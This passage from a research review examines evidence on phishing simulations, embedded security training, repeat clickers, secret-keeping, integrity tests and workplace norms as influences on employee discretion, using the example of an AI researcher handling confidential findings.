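Embedded training teaches only people who click, and in the median campaign that was about 10% of recipients. Over half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds. For one of the interactive lessons, half of the sessions lasted no measurable time, though software that blocks tracking may account for some of those. People reached the end and pressed the completion button in 24% of sessions. The completion rate was 23% for first lessons and 24% for later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to explain why so few people finished.

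Results for the few people who finished a lesson differed by format. Among staff who received interactive lessons, those who completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who completed none. Among staff who received static pages, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

Employees decided for themselves whether to finish the training, so these results don't establish that interactive lessons protect people or that static pages harm them. Someone who answers every question about a fake email may already be a careful reader of email. Static pages can look harmful because only people who click repeatedly get the chance to complete several lessons. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of phishing simulations. The records mix lasting differences between people with real changes in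 behaviour, and how someone behaves also determines how much training they receive.

Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier clicks, and they have a reasonable reply to the first objection. If finishing a lesson only showed that someone was careful, people who finished a static page should also have done better than those who didn't, and they did not. However, finishing a static page takes only a scroll and a click, while an interactive lesson requires answering every question. People completed 33% of the generic static lessons but only 16% of the generic interactive ones, so those who finished the interactive version may have been unusually careful.

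Comparing whole groups avoids this problem, because the organisation assigned the formats at random. The four trained groups had almost identical average click rates, between 11.9% and 12.2%. Both static groups did better than the control group, so static pages probably don't do much harm overall. Too few people finished the interactive lessons to shift a group's average, so those lessons could still be better for people who finish them. Finding out would require a trial that gets a random selection of employees to complete the lessons.

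### Two trials that found no benefit

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that embedded training made employees more susceptible to phishing. Over 15 months, a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a training page if they fell for an email. The page explained which clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional. The half offered training clicked 3,593 times and the other half 3,087 times. Those offered training also took dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, 27% more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

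One explanation is that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, and not all of them remembered the page, so this evidence is weak. Ho and colleagues point out that the page resembled their static lessons, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the groups given those lessons clicked less than the control group. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later and smaller study by Lain and other researchers, found a small benefit from training, although reminder emails that warned of consequences worked just as well.

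In the second trial, everyone in the trained groups had to complete the training, whether or not they had ever clicked. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. One group watched fifteen short videos and took a quiz. Another did the same and then practised on sample emails with immediate feedback. A control group had no training until the study ended. Within three months of the training, each person received one fake email.

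| Trial | Training | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | a lesson after each click | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues | an optional page after each failure | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Rozema and Davis | compulsory videos, with or without practice | 9.8% | 10.5% |

(The rates for Lain and colleagues assume that each half of the staff received half of the emails.)

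The title of Rozema and Davis's paper overstates their evidence. The company needed nearly everyone trained to comply with regulations, so the control group had only 462 people. With a group that small, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of about 3.5, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at the hospital. The comparison between the two kinds of training is much more reliable because each group had about 6,000 people. Adding practice made almost no difference, with 10.4% clicking after videos and practice and 10.6% after videos alone.

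The researchers also rated each email on the Phish Scale, developed by the US standards agency NIST, which counts an email as harder to detect if it has few visible mistakes and resembles the messages staff normally receive. Seven percent of people clicked on easy emails and 15% on hard ones. Trained staff clicked about 5 percentage points less often than untrained staff on hard emails, but 4 to 7 points more often on easy and medium ones. Rozema and Davis treat this pattern as unsupported, although by their own calculation chance would produce one at least as strong in only about 1 in 70 trials (p = 0.014). Probably fewer than 100 untrained people received a medium email, so it would be unwise to build a theory on the pattern without a repeat trial.

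### Laboratory studies and averages

Earlier studies were much more positive. Many took place in laboratories, where volunteers took a lesson and then sorted real emails from fake ones. According to Ho and colleagues, participants in one such study spent 15 minutes on the training. Such volunteers have set time aside to learn and know that some of the emails are fake, whereas an employee who clicks on a fake email at work is usually trying to get something else done.

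Sommestad and Karlzén (2019), in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, reviewed 48 papers and found that most results on training were favourable, but that many of the experiments had weak controls or sampling. Some studies only tracked click rates over time, which can make training look effective if the later emails are less convincing.

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies of security training of all kinds. The average effect on knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behaviour was very large (d = 1.02). The average effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.80. That range includes a large benefit as well as none, though Prümmer and colleagues read the result as showing a "clear inability" to change behaviour. The hospital result is only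 about 0.06 on the same scale. The average for behaviour may be too high, since some of the studies asked people to describe their own behaviour.

One of the researchers suggests in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, that each security behaviour may need its own form of teaching. Bullee and Junger (2020) offer some support for this in *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, which combines 19 experiments on resisting social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information or access. Intensive training worked better than light training, and narrowly focused training worked better than broad courses.

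Evidence on actual harm is scarcer still. Ho and colleagues mention a study of 7,089 South Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Employers care most about this outcome, but organisations that invest in training probably invest in other protection too, which may explain some of the difference.

### How quickly the gains fade

People tend to lose any gains from security training within months. In several studies that Ho and colleagues cite, participants did better on security tests straight after training, but four or five months later they scored no higher than before. In another study, the improvement was gone after one month. Staff who take a yearly course may therefore spend more than half the year no better prepared than they were before it.

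Monthly simulations should solve this problem, and regular reminders may partly explain why the hospital's trained groups did slightly better. But Ho and colleagues found no further reduction in clicks among people who had completed several lessons or spent more time on them. Yeng and colleagues (2026) primed some staff at a hospital with a message shortly before a phishing simulation. These staff clicked somewhat less than the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

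Phishing emails may also be improving faster than training. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a study in which internal emails written by AI worked as well as those written by communications professionals. AI also makes it easy to tailor a message to each recipient, which could matter a great deal because even crude tailoring works. When a researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands sent a phishing email to almost 600 colleagues, 19% responded to a generic version and 29% to one that addressed them by name.

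*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that an AI-written email is convincing only if it fits the recipient's work and avoids details that seem wrong. Its participants knew the messages were fake, so the study can't show how many people would fall for them in a busy inbox. The three large trials used emails written by human experts or taken from training companies' libraries, and none tested whether training helps against lures that an AI has tailored to each employee.

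### What a click measures

A phishing simulation measures whether someone recognises a deception, which is only a small part of discretion. A password is about as clearly labelled as information can be. People who type one into a fake login page know it is secret, but they think they are giving it to their own IT department. By contrast, the AI researcher whose friend asks about her new model isn't being deceived, but she has to work out whether her finding is dangerous and whether he should know about it.

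Not clicking on a phishing link doesn't always show good judgement. Sommestad and Karlzén mention an experiment in which the researchers first sent staff a genuine email, and only four in ten clicked on its link. Some employees who pass phishing tests are probably just ignoring their email. Similarly, a low count of leaks doesn't always show that employees are using good judgement.

Simulations may also make people less willing to speak up. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, an article from a British centre for security research, reports a laboratory experiment in which simulated phishing had some training benefits, but certain forms could harm wellbeing. The article also warns that fear of punishment can stop staff from reporting security incidents. A similar fear could discourage the AI researcher from admitting to her manager that she has already told her friend too much, even though an early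 warning might limit the damage.

### Giving things to a stranger

A few experiments come closer to testing discretion because someone asks for something directly and the person has to respond on the spot. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente. The callers said the researcher's computer was sending spam and that the solution was to visit a website, enter an employee number and run a program. Some departments had received a leaflet about scams one or two weeks earlier, and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

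Of the 26 people in the comparison group, 12 (46%) ran the program. Only one of the 11 who had received the leaflet a week earlier ran it (9%), but six of the 11 who had received it two weeks earlier did (55%). The benefit seems to have disappeared within two weeks, but the groups were tiny. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the one-week group against either of the others, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Bullée and colleagues also moved anyone who didn't remember the leaflet into the comparison group. People who remember a leaflet about scams may be more careful to begin with, which could exaggerate its effect.

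Bullée's doctoral research included larger versions of the experiment. According to the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), he had 162 employees phoned in the same way, and 17% of those who had received information about scams installed the software, compared with 40% of those who had not. In another experiment, a stranger went to the offices of almost 200 employees and asked for their keys. Of those who had received no prior information, 59% handed them over, sometimes along with their home and car keys, compared with 37% of those who had.

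These effects are far larger than anything in the phishing trials. The information covered a particular kind of trick and was given to whole groups, not only to people who had already failed a test. But the experiments were much smaller, so publication bias is a greater concern. Bullée, summarising the research in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, adds that the improvement disappeared when more time passed between the information and the attack. He recommends regular training with new material, because repeating the same message could be counterproductive.

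The key experiment is also a strong reason to be cautious about vignettes. When Bullée's team surveyed academic researchers, only 3% said they would give their office key to a stranger, and none said they would install software for an unknown caller. A course evaluated with questions like these could hardly have improved the answers, even though more than half of untrained staff gave up their keys when asked.

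In *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) tested requests for information that people might not think to protect the way they would an office key or a password. They approached shoppers in a Dutch town and asked for their email address, nine of the 18 characters of their bank account number and, if they shopped online, what they had bought and where. Some shoppers first answered questions designed to remind them of the dangers of such requests, and some received a warning not to give out personal information.

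Neither measure reduced what people disclosed, and there were signs that the warning increased it. Overall, 79% of the shoppers gave their email address and 44% gave the digits from their bank account number. About 90% of the online shoppers said what they had bought. Junger and colleagues conclude that people need to learn which personal information is sensitive. In Rest's terms, they think the shoppers failed at noticing, so a warning not to share sensitive information would have meant little to them. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and a warning in the street is much less training than a course. But of all these studies, this one is the most like the researcher's conversation with her friend, because the shoppers had to decide for themselves whether the information was worth protecting.

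## Stable differences between people

Training made little difference to how often hospital staff clicked on fake phishing emails, but some clicked far more often than others. If discretion is mainly a trait, the same people should keep failing, and an employer might do better to choose its staff carefully than to teach them. Records of repeated phishing tests can show how large these differences are. Research on secret-keeping and on honesty tests for job applicants comes closer to discretion, though it relies heavily on what people say about themselves.

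### How many people would fail by chance

In the hospital trial, the average employee failed about 12% of the eight monthly tests. Suppose everyone had exactly that chance each month, so that only luck decided who failed. The chance of passing all eight tests would be 0.88 multiplied by itself eight times. Someone who fails exactly once could do so in any of eight months, and there are 28 ways to choose two months out of eight and 56 ways to choose three. The chances are therefore:

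- no failures: 0.88⁸ = 0.360
- exactly one: 8 × 0.12 × 0.88⁷ = 0.392
- exactly two: 28 × 0.12² × 0.88⁶ = 0.187
- exactly three: 56 × 0.12³ × 0.88⁵ = 0.051

Subtracting the first figure from 1 gives the share who would fail at least once, subtracting the second from that gives the share who would fail at least twice, and so on. The table compares the results with what Ho and colleagues observed. The last column shows an invented workforce in which a fifth of the staff have a 28% chance of failing each test and the rest have an 8% chance, so the average is still 12%.

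| Failed at least | Everyone has a 12% chance | Observed | Invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 64.0% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| twice | 24.8% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
| three times | 6.1% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| four times | 1.0% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

Too many people never failed, and too many failed often, for luck to be the whole explanation. About 690 employees failed at least four times, but only about 190 would have by luck alone. One person failed every test. If everyone had the same 12% chance of failing each test, the chance of anyone in a workforce this size failing them all would be less than one in a thousand. The invented mix fits much better. Other mixes would fit too, but this one gives an idea of how much people differ.

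Even so, people who failed once or twice accounted for about two-thirds of all failures, while those who failed four or more times accounted for only about 15%. In the invented workforce, too, more than half of the failures come from the safer group, because it is four times as large. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, since hundreds of real employees passed seven tests and then failed the eighth.

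The large differences in strength between the lures can't explain the repeat failures. If people were all alike and received a typical set of the trial's emails, about 66% would fail at least once and only 0.8% at least four times, which is even further from what happened. A bigger problem is that some staff read little email. Ho and colleagues removed people who never logged in during the trial, but someone who logged in once a fortnight would still look careful. Staff also joined and left, so the average employee received about 7.5 emails, not eight. Receiving or reading fewer emails helps to explain why so many people never failed, but not why so many failed at least four times.

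### Repeat clickers

Security specialists call people who habitually fail phishing tests "repeat clickers". *Breaking Bad Email Habits* followed 19,341 staff at a large university through 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for people who had not.

Some of that gap may come from the click itself, which had no bad consequences and so may have made people bolder. The study estimates that a click, together with the lesson that followed it, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lasting differences between people would then explain about 40% to 90% of the gap. But these differences include people's jobs as well as their characters. For example, an administrator who regularly opens invoices from strangers has more reason to click than a historian on sabbatical.

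Susceptibility also seems to be partly specific to the message. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 4 percentage points when the two shared no forms of persuasion, such as authority or urgency, and by 11 when they used exactly the same ones. Someone who falls for urgent messages from the boss may rarely fall for offers of money, and a single score for "carelessness" would miss such differences.

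Reporting was a more persistent habit than clicking. Of the people who had reported one fake email, 43% reported the next, compared with 4% of everyone else. These are raw figures, and some of the difference may reflect who knew where to find the reporting button. Still, an employer looking for reliable people might learn more from who reports fake emails than from who avoids clicking on them.

Intensive training doesn't seem to lower repeat clickers' failure rate to that of their colleagues. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues in which people who had failed at least five phishing simulations in two years had to take an intensive course. Over the next five simulations, they still failed more often than other staff. The course may have reduced the difference, but finding out would require a comparison with repeat clickers who didn't take it.

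*Breaking Bad Email Habits* offers a more hopeful result. After lessons that appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious messages, a click raised the chance of another by only about 0.1 points. But each campaign had its own email and lesson, so 17 campaigns are too few to be sure that the lessons caused the smaller effect.

Researchers also report that repeat clickers check their email more often than other people, enjoy effortful thinking less, and believe more strongly that they control what happens to them. The link with checking email is at least partly due to exposure, because people who check more often have more chances to click in a hurry.

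Focusing on repeat clickers has a limited effect. In the hypothetical workforce, about 10% of staff would fail three or more of the eight tests, and roughly four-fifths of those would belong to the susceptible group. If the employer could make them as careful as everyone else, the overall failure rate would fall by about 1.6 points, close to the modest benefit of the hospital's training.

### Who reveals other people's secrets

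Keeping a secret is more like discretion than spotting a fake email, because the person usually knows what the information is and chooses whether to pass it on. Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, asked 152 people about secrets that someone they knew had confided in them. Together, they had heard 1,843 such secrets and passed on 475 (26%). In a similar study that included secrets people had overheard or learned in other ways, participants passed on 30%.

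The subject of a secret made some difference to whether people revealed it. Participants had revealed 18% of the confided secrets about mental health but 31% of those about lying to someone. Salerno and Slepian argue that people reveal secrets partly to punish behaviour that outrages them. In one experiment, participants imagined that a friend had told them a secret and begged them not to repeat it. When the secret involved something morally wrong, 34% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14% when it didn't.

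The pattern is weaker for real secrets. Among secrets learned by any route, each extra point on a ten-point scale of immorality was associated with 9% higher odds of revealing them. Among confided secrets, there was no overall link between immorality and revealing. Outrage still seemed to make people more likely to tell, but something else, perhaps loyalty, seemed to offset it.

These results suggest that a leak can come from strong principles as well as weak ones. The AI researcher might keep quiet about an embarrassing bug but tell her friend about a dangerous flaw because she thinks her employer is wrong to hide it. Revealing a secret is also not always a lapse. Participants had passed on 30% of the confided secrets about self-harm, and some may have done so to get help for a friend.

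Personality is only loosely related to how secretive people are about themselves. In *Who has secrets and who keeps them?*, Boland, Slepian and Ward (2024) gave people a list of 38 experiences that are commonly kept secret and asked which they had had and which they were hiding. Conscientious people had had fewer of the experiences but hid slightly more of the ones they'd had, while extraverts hid fewer. In a sample of 11,562 people, each point on the seven-point scale for conscientiousness was associated with hiding 0.15 more experiences, so someone at the top would hide only about one more than someone at the bottom. In a sample of 1,098 people who completed a longer questionnaire, the difference was about two. People in both samples were hiding an average of 13 or 14 experiences.

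Concern about how one appears to others was more strongly associated with secrecy. That makes sense for one's own secrets, but this concern might not protect other people's, since sharing impressive inside information can improve one's standing. Both Boland and colleagues and the study of revealed secrets relied entirely on self-reports.

Slepian and Kirby, in *To whom do we confide our secrets?*, found that compassionate and assertive people hear more secrets, while polite and enthusiastic people hear fewer. This shows whom people trust, but not whether that trust is deserved. Compassionate people also have more secrets to leak, so a fair comparison would have to count the secrets each person kept as well as those they revealed. Salerno and Slepian leave to future research how well different people keep secrets, although this question matters most for the trait explanation.

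### What integrity tests predict

For decades, employers have tried to measure job applicants' honesty with integrity tests, which are questionnaires designed to predict theft and other misconduct at work. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies and found an average correlation of 0.26 between test scores and misconduct, or 0.32 after adjusting for imperfect measurement of misconduct. A correlation of 0 would mean that the tests predict nothing, and 1 that they predict perfectly.

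The result depended heavily on who reported the misconduct. The adjusted correlation was 0.42 when employees described their own behaviour, 0.15 when researchers used employers' records, and 0.11 when other people described it. Someone willing to admit faults on the test will probably admit them on a survey too, which inflates the first figure. Records miss everything the employer never discovers, which lowers the second. The true correlation is probably between these two figures, but an employer that cares about undetected leaks cannot know where.

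Test publishers objected to the analysis. In *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) welcomed the link with misconduct but complained that the analysis contained coding errors and excluded several kinds of study, including laboratory experiments and comparisons of whole workplaces. They also resented the implication that publishers produce biased research. The suspicion had some basis, because publishers' studies had found a correlation of 0.27 between test scores and job performance, compared with 0.12 in other studies.

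In *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012), Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran argued that the database was incomplete and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Their *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) had put the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.41. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the kinds of study they excluded gave implausibly high correlations, up to 0.80 in studies that used lie detectors.

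Later work gives another reason to doubt the highest estimates. Employers can observe only the people they hire, who are usually more alike than the applicants were. This lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the usual adjustments have been systematically too large. Their criticism matters more for the older estimates of job performance than for the figure of 0.32 for misconduct, which was not adjusted in this way.

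To see what such correlations mean for hiring, suppose an employer hires only from the better-scoring half of its applicants. If test scores and conduct both follow bell curves, this is how many of the people it hires would belong to the better-behaved half of all applicants:

| Correlation with misconduct | Variation in misconduct explained | Hires from the better-behaved half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 0% | 50% |
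| 0.15 (employers' records) | 2% | 55% |
| 0.32 (all measures) | 10% | 60% |
| 0.42 (self-reports) | 18% | 64% |

With correlations of 0.15 and 0.32, average misconduct among the people hired would be about 0.12 to 0.26 standard deviations lower. That is at least as good as the hospital's phishing training, which achieved about 0.06, but the employer has to turn away half its applicants. The benefit for discretion could be smaller, because leaking, like theft, is a narrow kind of misconduct, and the tests in the 1993 analysis predicted theft alone less well than disruptive behaviour in general.

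The correlations may be modest partly because honesty depends on the situation. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, Sackett gives a quiz about five ways to get $20 that belongs to someone else: taking it from a friend's wallet in a locker room, from a cash drawer or from a cash machine, receiving it as extra change from a shop assistant, or finding it in a wallet on the street. Many people who would never take money from the friend's wallet would keep the extra change.

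### Screening for a rare leaker

Sackett's case for integrity tests rests on whether a workforce chosen with them behaves better overall. Using a test to find a particular dangerous person is much harder, because such people are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of an organisation's 10,000 employees will one day leak something seriously harmful, and that a test flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

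| | Serious leakers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 999 | 1,007 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 8,991 | 8,993 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 1,007 people flagged, or 0.8%, are serious leakers. Even if the test wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless staff, about 93% of the people it flagged would be harmless.

Real integrity tests are much less accurate than this. If serious leakers are the extreme end of the range of misconduct that these tests predict, a test with a correlation of 0.32 would place about four of the ten among the 1,000 worst scorers, and a test with a correlation of 0.15 would place about two there. A random selection of 1,000 people would include about one. Leakers who act out of moral outrage might score better on an honesty test than their colleagues, in which case the test would identify fewer of them.

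The harm from false alarms depends on what the employer does next. Sending 1,007 people an extra reminder does little harm, but denying them promotion would be unfair to nearly all of them. Phishing records are more useful for screening because failures are common and the employer sees each person's behaviour many times. The employer has no such record of how people handle dangerous secrets.

### Age and role

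Stable traits can still change over a lifetime. *Age and workplace deviance* (2023), a meta-analysis, examines why older employees break workplace rules less often than younger ones. People's personalities may mature as they take on responsibilities at work and at home. But employers also dismiss some of the worst offenders before they grow old, and older employees often have better jobs and more to lose. Comparing people of different ages at one moment can't separate these explanations.

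Role is even harder to separate from character. The hospital and university studies each followed people within a single organisation, where many kept the same job, inbox and manager. A repeat clicker might be a careless person or a careful person in a job that requires opening hundreds of attachments. An employer with several years of phishing records could tell the two apart by checking whether repeat clickers who changed departments kept clicking or soon behaved like their new colleagues.

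## Workplace norms and supervision

Some differences between people that look like differences in character may come from workplace norms. Surveys offer some support for this, because people who think well of their workplace also tend to report better conduct. But surveys can rarely show whether a workplace improves people's conduct or attracts people who already behave well, and two randomised trials found no clear effect.

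### Copying, correction and reward

Suppose the AI researcher joined her laboratory last month. At a conference dinner, a senior colleague tells stories about an unreleased model, and the head of the group laughs. She concludes that such stories are normal, despite the confidentiality agreement she signed in her first week. In another laboratory, the head might have changed the subject and spoken to the colleague privately the next morning.

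*An empirical investigation into the social, psychological, and structural correlates*, Brooker's (2026) doctoral thesis on bad research practice, gives two reasons why a researcher might copy her colleagues. She may feel that she has to keep up with them, or she may reason that anything they all do must be permissible. The thesis cites a study in which American scientists who led research projects were more likely to find questionable practices acceptable if they thought their peers considered those practices normal.

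People learn discretion partly from what happens after a breach. *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate* (Nazarovets, 2026) describes research on how scientists use gossip to warn one another about unreliable collaborators. Gossip can damage a person's reputation, but it rarely changes the conditions that allowed the problem. If someone tells confidential stories at dinner, colleagues might stop confiding in them without explaining why, and a newcomer who saw only the dinner would still think the stories were fine.

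People can be rewarded for talking even when nobody means to encourage it. A researcher with a surprising result gets invitations to speak, but she gets no credit for what she keeps confidential. Wanting to help can also lead people to talk. In one study of employees who had knowingly broken security rules, three motives accounted for 85% of cases: doing their own job better, getting something they needed, and helping others get their work done. Only 3% of breaches involved a wish to cause harm.

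Supervisors influence workplace norms. In *Creating an institutional research integrity culture* (Hoving, 2026), an article on a scientific publisher's blog, Lauran Qualkenbush of Northwestern University said that what supervisors communicate in their laboratories "sets culture", even when it contradicts her own classes on research integrity. She has seen the problem first-hand, but she also has some reason to blame supervisors if her students don't apply what she teaches.

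### Surveys of research climate

Researchers usually study these influences as "research climate". *Researchers' Perceptions of a Responsible Research Climate* defines climate as the shared meaning people attach to an organisation's policies and practices and to "the behaviours they see rewarded, supported, and expected". Most studies measure it by asking individuals what they think of their workplace.

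Nazarovets reviewed 229 studies of misconduct and questionable practices from 2016 to 2025, and classified 60 as covering climate or culture. About two-thirds of the 229 were surveys, and only 11 focused on supervisors or mentors. Most of the 229 studied people at a single point in time, so they can't show whether conduct changes when a workplace changes. The review describes how researchers study the subject and doesn't estimate effect sizes, but Nazarovets reports that climate often explains admitted misbehaviour better than career stage or discipline does.

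In one study in the review, research integrity officers cited weak supervision, inadequate mentoring and poor data management in cases where misconduct had occurred. Many of the researchers involved had already completed ethics training, which suggests that training is not enough. However, laboratories with no misconduct may have had many of the same weaknesses.

The largest survey seems at first to count against the norms explanation. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analysed answers from 39,699 researchers at 7,666 organisations in 34 countries. Respondents reported how often they had engaged in eight practices, such as adding undeserving authors to a paper or reviewing a manuscript carelessly. Differences between countries accounted for 1.69% of the variation in their answers, and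 differences between organisations for only 0.95%. Moving from an average organisation to one with worse conduct than five-sixths of the others would therefore change a person's expected score by only about a tenth of the standard deviation between people (√0.0095 ≈ 0.1).

Brooker and Allum identified organisations by the domain name in each person's email address, so their survey counted a university with hundreds of laboratories as one workplace. If laboratories accounted for half of the variation in conduct, and every large university had a similar mix of good and bad ones, the universities would have almost identical averages and the analysis would attribute the laboratories' influence to individuals. The survey is good evidence that few whole institutions are much worse than others, but it provides little evidence about the influence of the small group a researcher works in.

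People who described their working environment as collegial and free from harmful publication pressure reported slightly better conduct. A rating one standard deviation better was associated with questionable practices 0.10 standard deviations lower. Among people with permanent contracts, the link was about twice as strong early in a career (0.12) as late in one (0.06). This may be because newcomers are still learning what is normal, but they may also suffer more from pressure to publish, which the question combined with collegiality.

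Fair procedures for handling breaches were also associated with slightly better conduct, but providing integrity training had no clear link with conduct once Brooker and Allum took the working environment into account. The strongest predictor they emphasised was personal commitment to the ideals of science (0.15). One of the five questions they used to measure this was whether researchers should openly share new findings with colleagues, so a biologist who thought some findings were too dangerous to share might score as less committed.

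A newer survey, *Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026), compares workplace pressures with personality, using answers from 3,050 researchers who had volunteered for a further study. Publication pressure was associated with more questionable practices (0.12) and conscientiousness with fewer (0.07). Both associations are weak, and even the stronger one explains only about 1% of the variation by itself, so the results don't clearly favour either the trait explanation or the norms explanation.

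### What colleagues expect about security

Studies of office security report much stronger links with norms. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, in *Seeing the forest and the trees*, a 2017 conference paper, combined 25 studies of why employees follow their employer's security policies. The figures below are average effect sizes based on correlations:

| What employees believed | Link with compliance |
|---|---|
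| Following the policy is morally right | 0.54 |
| People who matter to them expect them to follow it | 0.54 |
| Senior managers are committed to security | 0.47 |
| The employer would detect a breach | 0.41 |
| Punishment would be severe | 0.11 |
| Following the policy brings rewards | 0.05 |

Twenty-one of the 25 studies measured compliance by asking people whether they planned to follow the policy, and the other four relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. Employees who want to look responsible may say both that their colleagues value security and that they follow the rules themselves. Self-reports also made integrity tests look far more accurate than employers' records did. Employers therefore have reason to be cautious about using these studies to justify spending less on threats and bonuses and more on getting managers to set an example.

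The link with other people's expectations was also much weaker in studies of specific policies, such as keeping anti-virus software up to date, than in studies of security policy in general (0.20 compared with 0.63). Agreeing that "people here take security seriously" may predict agreeing that "I take security seriously" without predicting much about any particular act. Declining to answer a friend's question is a particular act, so the lower figure seems the better guide to discretion.

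*Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls*, a larger and more recent meta-analysis of 183 studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, similarly found that informal controls were generally more effective than formal ones. Informal controls include a group's shared values and the standards individuals set for themselves. These personal standards could be a stable trait, so the result doesn't necessarily show that norms work better than formal controls.

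Liu and colleagues also argue that formal rules help indirectly, because employees gradually absorb them and come to expect one another to follow them. This is plausible, and it would mean employers don't have to choose between rules and culture. But the influence could also run the other way, if firms whose staff already care about security write and enforce better rules.

### Careful people in careful workplaces

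The main reason to distrust all these correlations is that careful people may choose careful workplaces. Suppose half of all researchers are careful and have a 10% chance of leaking something in a given year, while the other half are careless and have a 30% chance. Workplaces have no influence on either group. If four-fifths of the staff at laboratory A are careful, but only one-fifth at laboratory B, then the share of staff who leak each year will be:

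- laboratory A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%
- laboratory B: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

Laboratory B has nearly twice as many leakers as laboratory A, and its staff would probably call its climate lax. But moving any of them to laboratory A would not change whether they leak.

Such sorting could happen if cautious students avoid a supervisor known for gossip, or if a laboratory that handles sensitive work rejects applicants who talk too freely at interview. People who dislike secrecy may also leave such a laboratory. Surveys often adjust for age, field and seniority, but that wouldn't remove differences in character that nobody measured.

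Studies that follow people who change jobs would be most informative if the moves had nothing to do with conduct, such as when a laboratory closes. Randomly assigning people to supervisors would be even better, and some employers could do this with trainees who rotate between departments.

### A supervisor who does not object

In early 2021, a European team recruited 630 doctoral students in biomedical fields for two randomised trials that varied the workplace in a story. Each student read a short comic strip about a dilemma, such as whether to name the head of the department as an author of a paper to which he had contributed nothing. The student then chose between a good practice and a bad one, and did the same with a second dilemma.

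The second dilemma contained the experiment. In one trial, half the students also read that a postdoctoral researcher had faced a similar situation and chosen the bad practice. In the other, half read that the student in the story had consulted a supervisor, who did not object to it. These are the shares who chose the bad practice:

| Added detail | With the detail | Without it | Estimated difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
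|---|---|---|---|
| A postdoctoral researcher had chosen the bad practice | 43.2% | 45.4% | −1.6 (−11.9 to 8.8) |
| The supervisor did not object to it | 40.0% | 29.0% | 11.2 (−0.4 to 26.3) |

The postdoctoral researcher's example made no detectable difference. The team's main measure ran from −5 (definitely the good practice) to +5 (definitely the bad one). The supervisor's silence may have moved the average by 0.79 points, but the interval (−0.38 to 1.94) includes zero. If the shift is real, it is about 0.23 standard deviations, similar in size to the average benefit of a compulsory responsible-conduct course.

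The two groups that received no added detail give another reason for caution. They answered the same kind of question under similar conditions, yet 45% chose the bad practice in the colleague trial and 29% in the supervisor trial. In the first dilemma, before anyone had read about a colleague or a supervisor, 37% did. The supervisor may therefore seem influential partly because the comparison group in that trial behaved unusually well. The students in the second trial may also have been somewhat different, because it filled its places after the first.

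The trials don't rule out an effect of norms either. The team aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a one-point difference on the main measure, assuming a standard deviation of 2.5. The actual standard deviation was about 3.5, which reduces the chance to roughly 70%, and differences between the ten dilemmas reduce it further. With only about 15 students per dilemma in each group, the trials also couldn't show whether a supervisor matters more for some decisions than for others. Students' choices did vary widely between dilemmas. In the first round, 66% chose to exaggerate the importance of their findings, but only 10% chose to hide a mistake from a journal editor.

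Reading a sentence about a fictional supervisor is also a weak substitute for working under a real one for years. Every student, including those in the comparison groups, had already learned something about what is normal from a real laboratory. The supervisor in the story only failed to object, whereas a real one might praise the result, write references and decide who gets grants. Like most vignettes, the comic strips couldn't test whether a bad workplace stops people from noticing a problem.

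### How employees treat trade secrets

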